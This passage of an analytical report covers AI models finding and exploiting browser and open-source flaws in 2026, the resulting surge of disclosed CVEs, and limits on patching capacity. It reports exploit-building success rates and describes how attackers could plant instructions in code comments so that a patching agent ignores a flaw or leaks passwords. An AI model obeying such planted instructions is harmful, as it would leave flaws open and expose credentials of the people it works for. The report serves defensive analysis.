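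Insurance claims include some of those costs. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study* (2025) covers 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024, 98% of them from firms with less than $2 billion in revenue. The average incident cost these smaller firms $325,000, or about 0.3% of their average yearly revenue of $108 million. It cost the larger firms $11.9 million, or about 0.1% of their average of $12.5 billion. Average costs were lower in 2024, at $230,000 and $4.9 million, though some claims from that year may still grow.

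### Moved attackers or late results

The gap between large and small firms fits the idea that hardening protects those who can afford it and leaves attackers to find easier victims. Healey and Jain call the well-protected minority the "security one-percent" and say too many of the rest are near or below a "cyber poverty line". The Cyentia Institute offers similar guesses, including that criminals have turned to easy targets in large numbers and that big companies' security budgets have offset their growing exposure. But it says its data can't show the causes.

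Small firms could also have suffered more even if no attackers had shifted to them from large firms. A clinic that kept paper records in 2008 had little for a hacker to steal, but it would have become a target once it adopted online booking and digital files. Attackers have also kept hitting large companies, and the most damaging attacks of 2025 included those on Jaguar Land Rover and the retailer Marks & Spencer. The size gap is therefore good evidence that protection is unequal, but weaker evidence that protecting large firms harmed small ones.

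Better defence may still reduce harm, but after a delay. Healey and Jain allow for this, writing that lower threat has not "yet, at least" reduced consequences. They compare cybersecurity with carbon emissions, which rose with economic output until investment let some economies grow with far less pollution. A delay is plausible because companies keep old software for years after a safer version exists, and the costs of a breach can take years to become public.

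How plausible the delay is depends on which improvement is supposed to reduce losses. Dwell time had already fallen by almost two-thirds by 2015, so if quicker detection alone were enough, losses should have fallen by 2024. Most of the improvement in Veracode's software figures came after 2020, so its benefits could still be coming. After Bill Gates's memo of January 2002, damaging worms continued for more than two years before they became rare. Microsoft could send its fixes straight to most of the world's computers, so a hospital with a dozen suppliers would take longer to see results.

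Without a deadline, nobody can disprove the claim that harm is only lagging behind improvements in security. In 2024 Healey urged policymakers to say in advance whether they expected their measures to bring a sharp fall in harm, a gradual fall or merely slower growth. Incident rates at small firms could also help distinguish delay from displacement. If harm is only lagging, those rates should level off as the firms replace old products. If attackers are moving to small firms, the rates should keep rising while those for large firms stay flat or fall.

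Recent totals show no sign of improvement, though none of them separates small firms from large ones. The number of ransomware victims is growing, and IBM's average is at a record high. Internet crime losses known to the FBI also rose by 26% in 2025, according to DomainTools' *Cybersecurity Reading List* (2026).

By July 2026, Healey expected matters to get worse before they improved. He thought AI-driven defence would mainly benefit the security one percent and customers protected by the largest AI companies and platforms. Medical devices, industrial equipment and home routers would mostly lack that protection. He conceded that the internet might become safer once defenders had found and patched the old flaws, but only after "years of hell".

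## Firefox and Chrome searched by AI models

Healey's safer internet depends on defenders finding and patching the old flaws before attackers use them. Browser makers have gone furthest in doing this. In 2026 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, searched the browser's code with AI models and published detailed figures on the results.

### From 22 flaws to 271

Anthropic chose Firefox as a hard test for its models because it is one of the best-tested open-source programs. The company first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find old Firefox flaws that already had CVE numbers. The model found a high proportion of them, but it might have read about them in training, so Anthropic had it search the current version. Within 20 minutes it reported a use-after-free error in the JavaScript engine, which runs the programs in web pages. By the time Anthropic's researchers had checked and submitted that flaw, the model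 had found 50 more inputs that caused crashes.

In two weeks the model scanned almost 6,000 files, and Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports. All of them described real bugs, according to *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-two were vulnerabilities, and Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity, equal to almost a fifth of the high-severity flaws it fixed in 2025.

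Mozilla then built its own search system. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* explains that earlier models, which only read the code, raised too many false alarms to be useful, while newer ones can test whether a suspected bug is real. The system assigns a model one file, tells it that the code contains a bug and asks for a test case that triggers the bug. The model runs its test on a working copy of Firefox, and a monitoring tool detects any memory error. Many copies of the model work on different files at once. Mozilla's staff then remove duplicates, rate the bugs and fix them.

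In *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics*, the hours people spent checking reports made up much of the cost of each flaw. A test that reliably triggers a memory error does most of that checking, which changes the cost calculation. People still have to write and review the fixes, and more than 100 contributed code to Mozilla's effort.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, found the largest batch of flaws. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for security work, and its skill came from general improvements in programming and reasoning. Mozilla had early access, and Firefox 150, released that month, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found. Mozilla rated 180 of them high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in each month of 2025 and 60 to 70 in February and March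 2026.

| Who or what found the bug | Fixed in April 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in Firefox 150 | 271 |
| Mythos Preview, fixed in other releases | about 37 |
| Other AI models in Mozilla's system | about 37 |
| Mozilla's fuzzers and other methods | about 37 |
| Outside researchers | 41 |

Mozilla's AI system therefore found about 345 of the 423 bugs, or four in five. The three figures of 37 are approximate because Mozilla said only that 111 bugs split roughly into thirds.

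Mozilla rated 180 of the flaws high-severity based on the type of memory error they cause, without trying to build exploits. Most such flaws would give an attacker control only inside the browser's sandbox, not over the whole computer. Several of the examples Mozilla published were sandbox escapes, which are useful only as a later part of an exploit chain. Fuzzers rarely find sandbox escapes, so the AI search covered an area that had received little systematic testing.

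The search also tested Mozilla's earlier hardening. In recent years several researchers had escaped the browser's sandbox by exploiting one type of weakness in its privileged main process. Mozilla changed the design to block the whole approach instead of fixing each case. Its engineers later saw in the logs of the AI search that the models had tried this route many times and failed. This is unusually direct evidence that removing a class of flaw works, because nobody had told the models to avoid the route.

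### From a flaw to an exploit

Anthropic also tested whether its models could use the flaws they found. It gave Opus 4.6 the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had reported to Mozilla and asked it to build exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred attempts cost about $4,000 and produced two working exploits. Both worked only on a test version without the sandbox and some other protections. Anthropic concluded in March that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them, which favoured defenders, but doubted that this gap would last.

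About a month later, Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, which built a working exploit 181 times and got partway to control another 29 times. If they made between 300 and 600 attempts, the success rate rose from less than 1% to between 30% and 60%. Like the earlier exploits, these took over only the JavaScript engine, and Mozilla had already fixed the flaws with the release of Firefox 148.

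The improvement extended beyond Firefox. Anthropic regularly runs its models on about 1,000 open-source programs and grades the worst crash they cause on a five-step scale, where the fifth step is full control of the program. Opus 4.6 reached the third step once. Mythos reached the fifth on ten fully patched programs. It also built an exploit chain against a web browser that used four flaws and escaped the browser's and the operating system's sandboxes. Some Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit by morning. Skilled labour has been a large part of the cost of defeating a browser, and this result suggested that attackers might soon need less of it.

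### What an attacker would have to spend

Most attackers could not use Mythos Preview, so their costs depend on the models they can get. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tested seven generally available models on one critical flaw in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. The flaw was not in the models' training data. In the first half of 2026, the best model available ran for 25 hours at a cost of $350 without finding it. In July, a model found it for $43. In September, one found it in 13 minutes for $4.24, a tenfold drop in cost in about two months.

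Xint sells tools that search for flaws, so it gains if customers think attackers can do the same cheaply. The test also covers only one flaw, which Xint knew was there. An attacker who doesn't know where to look must also pay for the searches that find nothing, and Anthropic's searches give a better idea of that cost. Several hundred runs on the video program FFmpeg cost roughly $10,000 and found several important vulnerabilities. In addition, a flaw in V8 is only the first part of an exploit chain.

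In October 2026 the research group Epoch AI published *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), which tested a later stage of an attack. Because Firefox is open source, anyone can read a fix when Mozilla adds it to the public code, which may be before users receive it. During this period, called the patch gap, attackers can work out what the fix repairs and attack people who don't have it yet. The researchers gave this task to GLM 5.3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. The model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker, without the visitor clicking anything on the page.

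The method worked on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only what was public when each came out. The fastest attempt took 12 hours. Each version cost about $1,000 to defeat, after more than $100,000 of preparation and testing.

In its 2024 price list, Crowdfense offered up to $300,000 for a Firefox exploit. An attacker who spent $1,000 on a new exploit every week would pay about $150,000 in the first year, including preparation, and $52,000 in each later year. The products differ, since Crowdfense's clients want full control and secrecy, while Epoch AI's exploit read files in a test environment. Even so, the running cost is surprisingly low for a browser whose maker had just fixed hundreds of flaws.

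Firefox's protections made the attack harder. The newly fixed flaw let the model tamper with the browser's memory but not read files on the computer, so the model had to add more stages to the attack. On the most recent versions, every attack also needed a second, unpublished flaw. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which patched it in Firefox 159 on 27 October. Attackers who want to repeat the method now need another flaw to replace it.

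Ament and colleagues also spent about $100,000 trying similar attacks on Chrome, and all of them failed. That suggests Chrome costs more to defeat than Firefox, though they warned that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They named Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, whose weights were due in early November.

Closed software has a patch gap too. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that a patch can guide attackers to the flaw even without the source code. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reported that Mythos turned newly disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working exploits in hours, a job that used to take weeks. The hundreds of fixes that protect people who update quickly therefore also help attackers target everyone else.

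### Can the maker find them all?

Mozilla drew a hopeful conclusion from its results. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, as saying that defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all". Mozilla added that Mythos had found nothing an elite human researcher could not have found. If so, the models are quickly finding flaws of a familiar kind, and those flaws could run out.

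The maker has an advantage in such a search because it can examine code before releasing it, when nobody can attack it yet. Once the maker fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use it against anyone who updates. Carlini and colleagues compare AI models to fuzzers, which people once feared would help attackers but are now a basic tool of defence. They expect defenders to gain more from AI in the long run, but think attackers could have the advantage for a while if AI companies release models carelessly.

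Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe's more general model of attacks that exploit software flaws, in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), found that when both sides invest more, attackers benefit at low levels of investment and defenders at high levels. Suppose attackers and a program's maker are equally likely to find any given flaw. Attackers can use only the flaws that they find and the maker misses, and the number of these first rises and then falls as both sides search more.

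| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that only attackers have found |
| --- | --- |
| 1% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 25 |
| 90% | 9 |
| 99% | 1 |

Better tools for both sides first help attackers and then hurt them. But even when each side finds 99% of the flaws, attackers have a 63% chance of holding at least one that the maker missed. That chance falls below 10% only when each side finds about 99.9%. An attack that requires a chain of flaws is harder, because the attacker needs one the maker missed for every stage.

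The example assumes that the two sides search independently. If they use the same model in the same way, they will tend to find the same flaws, and attackers will find fewer that defenders have missed.

### Whether Firefox is running out of flaws

Mozilla's monthly chart ends with April's 423 fixes, and in May the company said it had not yet found all the old bugs. Later evidence comes from single releases and other models. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber After AI Helps Find 81 Firefox Flaws* (2026) reported 81 previously unknown flaws found with a specialised OpenAI model, some months after the Mythos search.

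Taken alone, those two results look encouraging. Suppose GPT-6 Cyber and Mythos were equally good at finding Firefox flaws, and nothing else changed between their searches. The second search found 30% as many flaws as the first, so each search would have found about 70% of the flaws present. Firefox would then have had about 387 flaws at the start and about 35 after both searches.

Later releases rule out such a low number. Mozilla listed 76 flaws at the end of September (Antipov, *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими*, 2026), and Firefox 159 fixed 167 in late October (TecStudio, *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI*, 2026). Even if Firefox 159 had included fixes for all 81 flaws found with GPT-6 Cyber and all 35 that should have remained, the total would have been only 116.

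These counts need care because Mozilla changed both its release schedule and how it lists flaws. It now releases a new version every two weeks, with smaller updates in between, so each version has less time to collect fixes. Mozilla used to group the memory flaws its own staff found under a few CVE numbers, and three such entries in Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), who work on security at Mozilla, report in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that each bug now gets its own entry, and they warn that CVE counts alone are not a reliable measure of security. The recent figures should therefore be closer to April's count of individual bugs than to Mozilla's older lists.

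If Mozilla fixes 76 to 167 flaws per version and releases two versions a month, it would fix about 150 to 330 a month. That is below April's peak but at least five times the rate in 2025. But two versions are a small sample, and the count can stay high while the number of remaining flaws falls if the search covers more of the code each month. A clearer test would run the same model, with the same budget, every few months on code written before 2026. Each run would find fewer flaws if Firefox were running out of old ones.

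Google fixed a record 429 flaws in Chrome in June, according to 何 (2026) in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. 何 also reported that security fixes take up 27% of the Firefox team's engineering effort, up from about 10% a year earlier.

### A new tail with each model

Ondrej Vlcek, who runs the security company AISLE, accepts that the number of flaws is finite but thinks the industry is nowhere near finding them all. He argues in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities* that each stronger model makes the easy flaws worthless, because everyone finds them, and also brings harder flaws within reach. He reports that when different search tools examine the same code, their findings barely overlap. When two thorough searches overlap so little, many flaws usually remain.

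AISLE sells such a search tool, so it benefits if customers believe a general-purpose model isn't enough. Vlcek's other evidence is the rising price of exploits, now $7 million to $9 million at the top of the market by his account. Prices are weaker evidence, since buyers also pay for exclusivity and some have larger budgets. But the pattern he describes fits Firefox, where Opus 4.6 found 22 flaws, Mythos found hundreds more within two months, and a third model then found 81 that Mythos had missed or that programmers had since added. It also fits OpenBSD, where reports of old flaws had slowed years before an AI search found dozens.

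Vlcek also argues that a defender who uses the same public model as an attacker achieves only a tie, because both find the same flaws at the same time. That is true of software already in use, where attackers can exploit a flaw until the fix reaches users. But a tie is enough for unreleased code, because the maker can fix the flaw before anyone can exploit it.

New code keeps adding flaws, as it did in Android, so the maker can never finish searching. If scanning new code before release caught nine flaws in ten, then once the old code was clear, a tenth as many flaws would remain as without scanning. Mozilla said in May that it planned to scan each change as programmers submit it, and expected this to work at least as well as searching whole files. Over several years, that may matter more than the 271 fixes in one release, because fewer flaws would reach users.

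### The head start

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it gave access to a limited group of technology companies and open-source developers through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar models. It did not release the model to the public. Mozilla was not a member of Project Glasswing and got access through its existing work with Anthropic, according to Privacy Guides' *Mozilla Used Mythos to Fix 271 Firefox Bugs* (2026). OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak.

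Defenders' head start lasts until attackers can get a model about as good. Open-weight models matter most because their developers can't withdraw them or monitor their use once the weights are public. Epoch AI used GLM 5.3 to attack Firefox, and none of the companies providing the model refused the requests, although these presented the work only as a security exercise.

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models in cyber skills, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap at six to seven months in October. The two groups may have measured it differently, so the higher October figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again. With a gap of four to seven months, open-weight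 models would have matched Mythos, which was announced on 7 April, between early August and early November.

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that progress in open-weight models had already overtaken the dispute about restricting Mythos. He was right that a restriction can't keep such abilities from attackers for long. But even a few months can be valuable to a software maker that can quickly find flaws and release fixes. Firefox and Chrome now update every week, so a head start of six to seven months gives their makers 26 to 30 chances to send out fixes.

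For most other software, the head start is barely long enough. Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw no later than 135 days after reporting it, a basic period of 90 days plus 45 more. If a maker took 90 days to produce a patch and owners installed it in 87 days, the median Moody's found for known exploited flaws, half of the owners would have the fix 177 days after the report, a few days before a six-month head start ended. If the maker took all 135 days, half would have it after 222 days, too late even for a seven-month head start. If the head start lasted only about 120 days, the shortest gap in the AI Security Institute's estimate, most owners would still be unprotected when it ended in both cases.

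Those calculations count from the day a flaw was reported, but many flaws were reported later than they were found. Anthropic had people check the most serious findings before sending them to software makers. When it announced Mythos, makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found.

Defenders could renew their head start with each new model if they always get the strongest one several months before attackers have an equal one. They could then be the first to search for each new set of flaws that Vlcek describes. This works only if AI companies keep restricting their best models at first and no spy agency has an equally good model. It also helps only makers who have access to the model and can fix the flaws it finds. The owner of an unsupported VPN gateway would gain nothing, because its maker no longer produces fixes, while attackers could search its code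 as soon as a capable open-weight model appeared.

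## The 2026 surge of disclosed flaws and the capacity to patch

Mozilla and Google can get a browser fix to most users within days. Fixes for most other software reach users through volunteers, suppliers and busy IT departments. In 2026, AI models began finding flaws in that software too.

### A record year

The Register counted more than 100,000 CVEs published in 2026 by 13 November, over twice the total for 2025 (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). Google's figures show monthly new CVEs rising from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August (Markovic, 2026, *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*). *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse* (Rosendahl, 2026) put the year's total at just over 70,000 by the end of September. If these counts are comparable, almost 30,000 more CVEs were published in the following six weeks or so, about 20,000 a month.

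Microsoft's monthly releases grew even faster. Dontje (2026), in *There's only so much code*, an article from Cisco's research unit Talos, put the average before June at about 100 flaws a month. September's release had 975 and October's 1,415. Serious flaws increased too. Emberson (2026), in *Disclosed CVEs*, counted about 1,300 high- and critical-severity flaws from notable organisations in June, 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos.

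The number of flaws that attackers were known to use rose much less. Rosendahl, also at Talos, found that by the end of September CVEs were up 105% on the previous year, while additions to CISA's KEV catalogue were up 37%. *CISA KEV 2026* (2026), a later count by the small technology firm KBY Technologies, found 324 additions by 27 November, up 45% from 224 in the same period of 2025. The table combines these sources for selected months. The July figure for Microsoft comes from The Register.

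| Month in 2026 | New CVEs | Microsoft flaws | KEV additions | KEV additions, same period of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| January | 5,045 | about 100 | 17 | 14 |
| July | – | 622 | 26 | 20 |
| August | 10,740 | – | 31 | 15 |
| September | – | 975 | 43 | 16 |
| October | – | 1,415 | 36 | 31 |
| 1–27 November | – | – | 42 | 10 |

The number of disclosed flaws is a poor measure of the work they cause. In October, critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind much of the web, set off a worldwide rush to patch. In mid-November, The New York Times reported a serious flaw in Java, which about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use. These flaws add little to the year's total, but thousands of other products depend on PHP and Java, so owners have to work out which of their systems contain the faulty code before they can fix anything. Dontje notes that defenders had the same problem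 with the log4j flaw in 2021, because their inventories seldom listed log4j.

### Which flaws AI finds

Google's September analysis covered disclosures and attacks from January 2025 to August 2026. Google judged that AI had probably found some of the flaws. Half of these could let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of the other flaws. Google rated 39% of the probable AI discoveries as low risk, compared with 69% of the rest.

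Google's researchers thought the difference largely reflected where people pointed the tools, since research programmes tend to use AI agents on infrastructure and on code that guards sensitive privileges. It therefore doesn't show that AI is inherently more likely to find dangerous flaws. The sample is also incomplete, because CVE records have no standard label for AI discovery and cloud companies often fix such flaws on their own servers without requesting a CVE number.

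Attackers use some of these flaws. An AI research agent from the company Hacktron found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software that let an outsider run commands without logging in. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within a week.

Overall, though, attackers seem to exploit AI-found flaws about as often as others. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) checked 1,061 flaws credited to AI against the company's catalogue of exploited flaws and found 14, or 1.3%. The ratio for all flaws in the same half-year was 1.4%. By 9 November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) had traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, of which attackers had exploited two. About six would be expected at the general rate, but many of the 442 are recent, so attackers may yet exploit more of them.

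Google found a much smaller share of flaws exploited, 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026. The two companies collect evidence differently. VulnCheck takes reports from dozens of sources, including firms that watch for attacks on small website add-ons. It recorded 495 newly exploited flaws in six months, while Google recorded 141 in eight months.

### Why attackers use so few

Hinton (2026), in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says*, reports Talos's explanation that attackers need only enough working flaws to reach their targets and can use the same ones against many organisations. A gang with a reliable way into a popular firewall gains little from another 50 flaws in office software. This explains why the share of flaws exploited was small long before 2026. In VulnCheck's data, it peaked at only 2.7% in the second half of 2023.

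The extra flaws can still do harm, because the number exploited can rise while the share exploited falls. If attackers use 14 flaws out of 1,000 one year and 20 out of 2,000 the next, the share falls from 1.4% to 1%, but owners have six more exploited flaws to defend against. In Google's data, the share has barely fallen. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in eight months, or about 18 a month, up two-thirds from 11 a month in 2025. Disclosures rose by at least 80% over the same period, assuming 2025 had no more than 50,000. Google attributes most of the growth in exploited flaws to n-days, and suggests that attackers may be using AI to turn patches and public descriptions into exploits.

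Another explanation is that makers and owners fixed many flaws before attackers could use them. VulnCheck's figures for early 2026 are consistent with this. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication, almost the same as in comparable periods of 2024 and 2025, although far more flaws were available. The share attacked on or before the day of publication fell from 29% in 2025 to 23%. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, 2026) reports that VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity concluded that AI was so far helping defenders more than attackers. But the number would also have stayed near 200 if attackers already had all the flaws they could use, whether or not anyone had patched the others.

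The exploitation of older flaws is a reason not to rely on patches. By the end of September, a third of the flaws added to KEV in 2026 had CVE numbers from 2025 or earlier. Rosendahl reads this as a sign of a patch gap, since fixes for most of those flaws had probably been available for months. By late November the share was 29%, by KBY Technologies' count, partly because so many new flaws had been added to the list.

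Those old entries also show how late evidence of an attack can arrive, which is the best reason to distrust the 2026 figures. Of VulnCheck's 495 flaws, 61% had their first known attack more than a month after publication and 30% more than a year after, with a median of 80 days. These figures probably understate the delay, because earlier years produced fewer flaws for attackers to return to. At that median, half of the first known attacks on flaws published in mid-October 2026 would not be recorded until the new year.

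The comparison with Microsoft's releases is especially weak. Talos reported that attackers had exploited one of October's 1,415 flaws, but it published that count on 13 October, the day the patches came out, so the count could include only flaws already used as zero-days. September's count of three has had a little more time to grow.

KEV additions sped up in the autumn, as expected if attacks follow disclosures after a delay. CISA added about 25 flaws a month from January to July and about 39 a month from August to 27 November. The increase over the same months of 2025 is larger, from 72 to 152, but additions were unusually low in autumn 2025. The number of entries that CISA linked to ransomware was flat, at 28 against 29, so the increase hasn't yet appeared in ransomware, the crime that costs victims most. KBY Technologies concedes that a change in CISA's own working methods could also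 affect the totals.

CISA's KEV catalogue omits some flaws that attackers exploit. VulnCheck runs decoy machines with real flaws, and in the first half of 2026 it saw attackers exploit 61 flaws on them, of which CISA had listed only 12. VulnCheck sells information about exploited flaws, so it gains if customers think the free government list is incomplete, but the gap is too wide to dismiss. The KEV total also counts each flaw once, whether it let a spy into one company or criminals into 10,000.

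Attackers' limited demand for flaws is the best of the three explanations for the low share exploited in any year. Delay is the best reason to expect more attacks on the flaws of 2026. The evidence that patching kept the share low is mostly indirect, and much of what is known about patching in 2026 concerns fixes not yet made.

### Where fixes pile up

Someone first has to check that a reported flaw is real and decide how urgent it is. A programmer then writes and tests a fix, and every owner of the software has to deploy it, often after testing it again. Finding more flaws protects people only if all of these stages keep up.

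Anthropic (2026) publishes unusually complete figures on the early stages for the flaws its Claude models have found in open-source software. These are the totals for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
| --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by the models | 37,966 |
| Checked by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 5,087 |
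| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

Anthropic calls human checking the rate-limiting step. The number of possible flaws grew by about 15,000 between late May and early November, or 2,800 a month. The number reported to maintainers was 1,596 on 22 May, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and grew by about 650 a month over the same period. Anthropic had also not passed on roughly 4,100 of the flaws confirmed by the firms checking them, though some of those were duplicates. In June, VulnCheck estimated that clearing the backlog at the pace then would take about 2.4 years.

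The other 3,225 reports went straight to maintainers without an outside check. This avoids the wait for outside review but leaves maintainers with more reports to check. Many maintainers are volunteers, and checking false reports takes time from fixing real flaws. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that open-source projects can opt into. VulnCheck found that the project behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of the 34 published OSS Scanner reports it received, confirmed six as low-severity flaws and not yet assessed the other nine. In contrast, the outside firms confirmed 94% of the findings they checked.

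The two rates measure different things. The firms count a flaw as real even if the maintainer already knew about it or doesn't plan to fix it, perhaps because nobody can reach the faulty code. Curl's rejections also come from a single project that many researchers had already searched. Still, the scarce resource is maintainers' time, and curl's rate is probably closer to what maintainers of similar software would see.

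VulnCheck calls Glasswing a failure because Anthropic's public ledger lists only 217 fixes. Anthropic's main count is 629 fixes, but even that leaves seven in eight reported flaws without a known patch. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German comparison of the two companies' figures, concludes that part of the criticism holds and part rests on a misreading. It also notes that the ledger omits fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own software, so outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project.

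Between 8 September and 2 November, the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates rose from two to about 1,670. VulnCheck takes this as proof that other people find and report the same flaws while Anthropic's reports wait. Such a sudden jump could also mean that Anthropic had just started to mark duplicates, some of which its own models may have produced. If most of the duplicates do come from other finders, the wait is dangerous, because some of those finders could be attackers.

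The usual 90-day wait before publication is under strain for the same reason. According to Hinton, some researchers now publish immediately, arguing that any AI could find the same flaws. Immediate publication warns owners, but it also reveals the flaw to every attacker before a patch exists.

### Deciding what to fix first

An organisation that can't install everything has to choose. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, Mandiant's advice to security teams, suggests a score from 0 to 100:

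score = 0.2 × severity + 0.4 × exposure of the machine + 0.4 × evidence of attacks

Suppose a flaw has a severity of 98, but it sits on an internal machine with no sensitive data (25) and its exploit is only theoretical (25). Its combined score is about 40. Another flaw has a severity of 70, but it sits on an internet-facing machine that holds customer data (100) and attackers are already exploiting it (100). Its combined score is 94. A team that sorted by severity alone would fix the first flaw before the second, even though the second is more urgent.

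AI makes the score less useful for ranking flaws. Under evidence of attacks, Mandiant gives 75 points to any type of flaw that AI agents can easily exploit, even if no attack is known. As models improve, more flaws will move from 25 to 75, which adds 20 points to each one's total. If half the list moves up, a team can no longer use the score to decide where to start.

CISA's directive BOD 26-04 requires US federal agencies to use a similar ranking. According to VulnCheck's half-year report, the deadline for patching can be as short as three days, depending on whether a flaw is under attack, whether attackers can automate its use, how much control it gives them, and whether the machine is open to the internet. KEV also has a new column marking flaws for which agencies must look for an intruder, because a patch doesn't remove someone already inside. That is sensible, but it adds work to urgent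 fixes.

The number of urgent flaws is growing too. Tenable, which contributes data to Verizon's yearly breach report, says organisations faced significantly more known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) in the 2026 edition than a year earlier. An owner who waits for evidence of attacks will sometimes be too late, as in the BeyondTrust case, where attackers needed only four days.

### AI-written patches

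AI agents can write fixes as well as find flaws. Fixes for memory errors are the easiest to check, because the agent can rerun the input that caused the crash. Czarniak recommends AI audits mainly for memory errors in older C and C++ code.

Many flaws in business software have no such test. Whether a clerk should be able to open another clerk's files depends on rules that may not be written down, and a patch based on a model's wrong guess can close the hole but lock out people who need access. Models can also miss a safeguard hundreds of lines away from the code they are examining. A crash isn't always reliable evidence either, since a badly built test can bring down an unrelated process, which the agent can mistake for confirmation of a flaw.

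An agent with permission to change code is a new target for attackers. They could hide instructions in a comment or a third-party component that tell the agent to ignore a flaw or leak passwords. Czarniak advises giving each agent a short-lived credential for only the code under review, and making a named person accountable for it.

Writing patches faster helps only where writing them is the slowest stage. If a hospital can test and install 40 updates a month and its suppliers send 60, it falls behind by 20 a month. If AI lets the suppliers send 120, the hospital falls behind by 80 a month. Automated testing inside the hospital would help it more than another AI that writes patches.

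### Contractors and outages

Large companies can hire more people to patch flaws. According to Hendrix and Faler, CNBC reported in October that Bank of America had brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found. Dontje thinks the biggest software vendors can also handle the pressure for now, while open-source projects are flooded. A clinic can't hire contractors on that scale, so the surge may widen the gap between large and small organisations already seen in the loss records.

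Rushed updates can cause damage. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. Hendrix and Faler, citing The Wall Street Journal, interpreted these outages as a sign that the rush to patch was causing failures.

The official explanations link only one of the outages to the patching of flaws that AI had found. The Associated Press (November 2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, reported that the US director of national intelligence gave this as the cause of the National Security Agency's outage. Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. A hurried update is a plausible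 cause of any single failure, but big networks also fail for ordinary reasons, and five failures in one week may be a coincidence.

Even one such outage can slow patching elsewhere. An administrator who has seen an update take down a large agency has good reason to test the next one for longer, which gives attackers more time to exploit the unpatched flaws.

### A queue of open flaws

*A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Yun, Etcibasi et al., 2026) models unpatched flaws as a queue. Each flaw leaves the queue when defenders patch it or attackers exploit it. In the model, defenders have a fixed total capacity to patch, but attacks grow in proportion to the number of open flaws, because each is another way in.

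Over a long period, as many flaws must leave the queue as join it, so

flaws exploited = new flaws − flaws patched

In one example, five new flaws arrive in each period and defenders can patch 2.5. Yun and colleagues then suppose that AI quadruples either all the rates or only those at which flaws arrive and are attacked. The simulated figures are lower than the formula implies, for reasons the paper doesn't explain, but they show the same pattern.

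| Case | New flaws | Patching capacity | Exploited, by the formula | Exploited, in the simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.06 |
| AI speeds up both sides | 20 | 10 | 10 | 8.24 |
| AI speeds up everything except patching | 20 | 2.5 | 17.5 | 13.23 |

If AI speeds up only one side, attackers exploit about six or seven times as many flaws, which exceeds the fourfold increase in new flaws. If AI speeds up both sides, the queue of unpatched flaws stays the same length and each flaw stays open for a quarter as long, but attackers still exploit four times as many flaws in each period.

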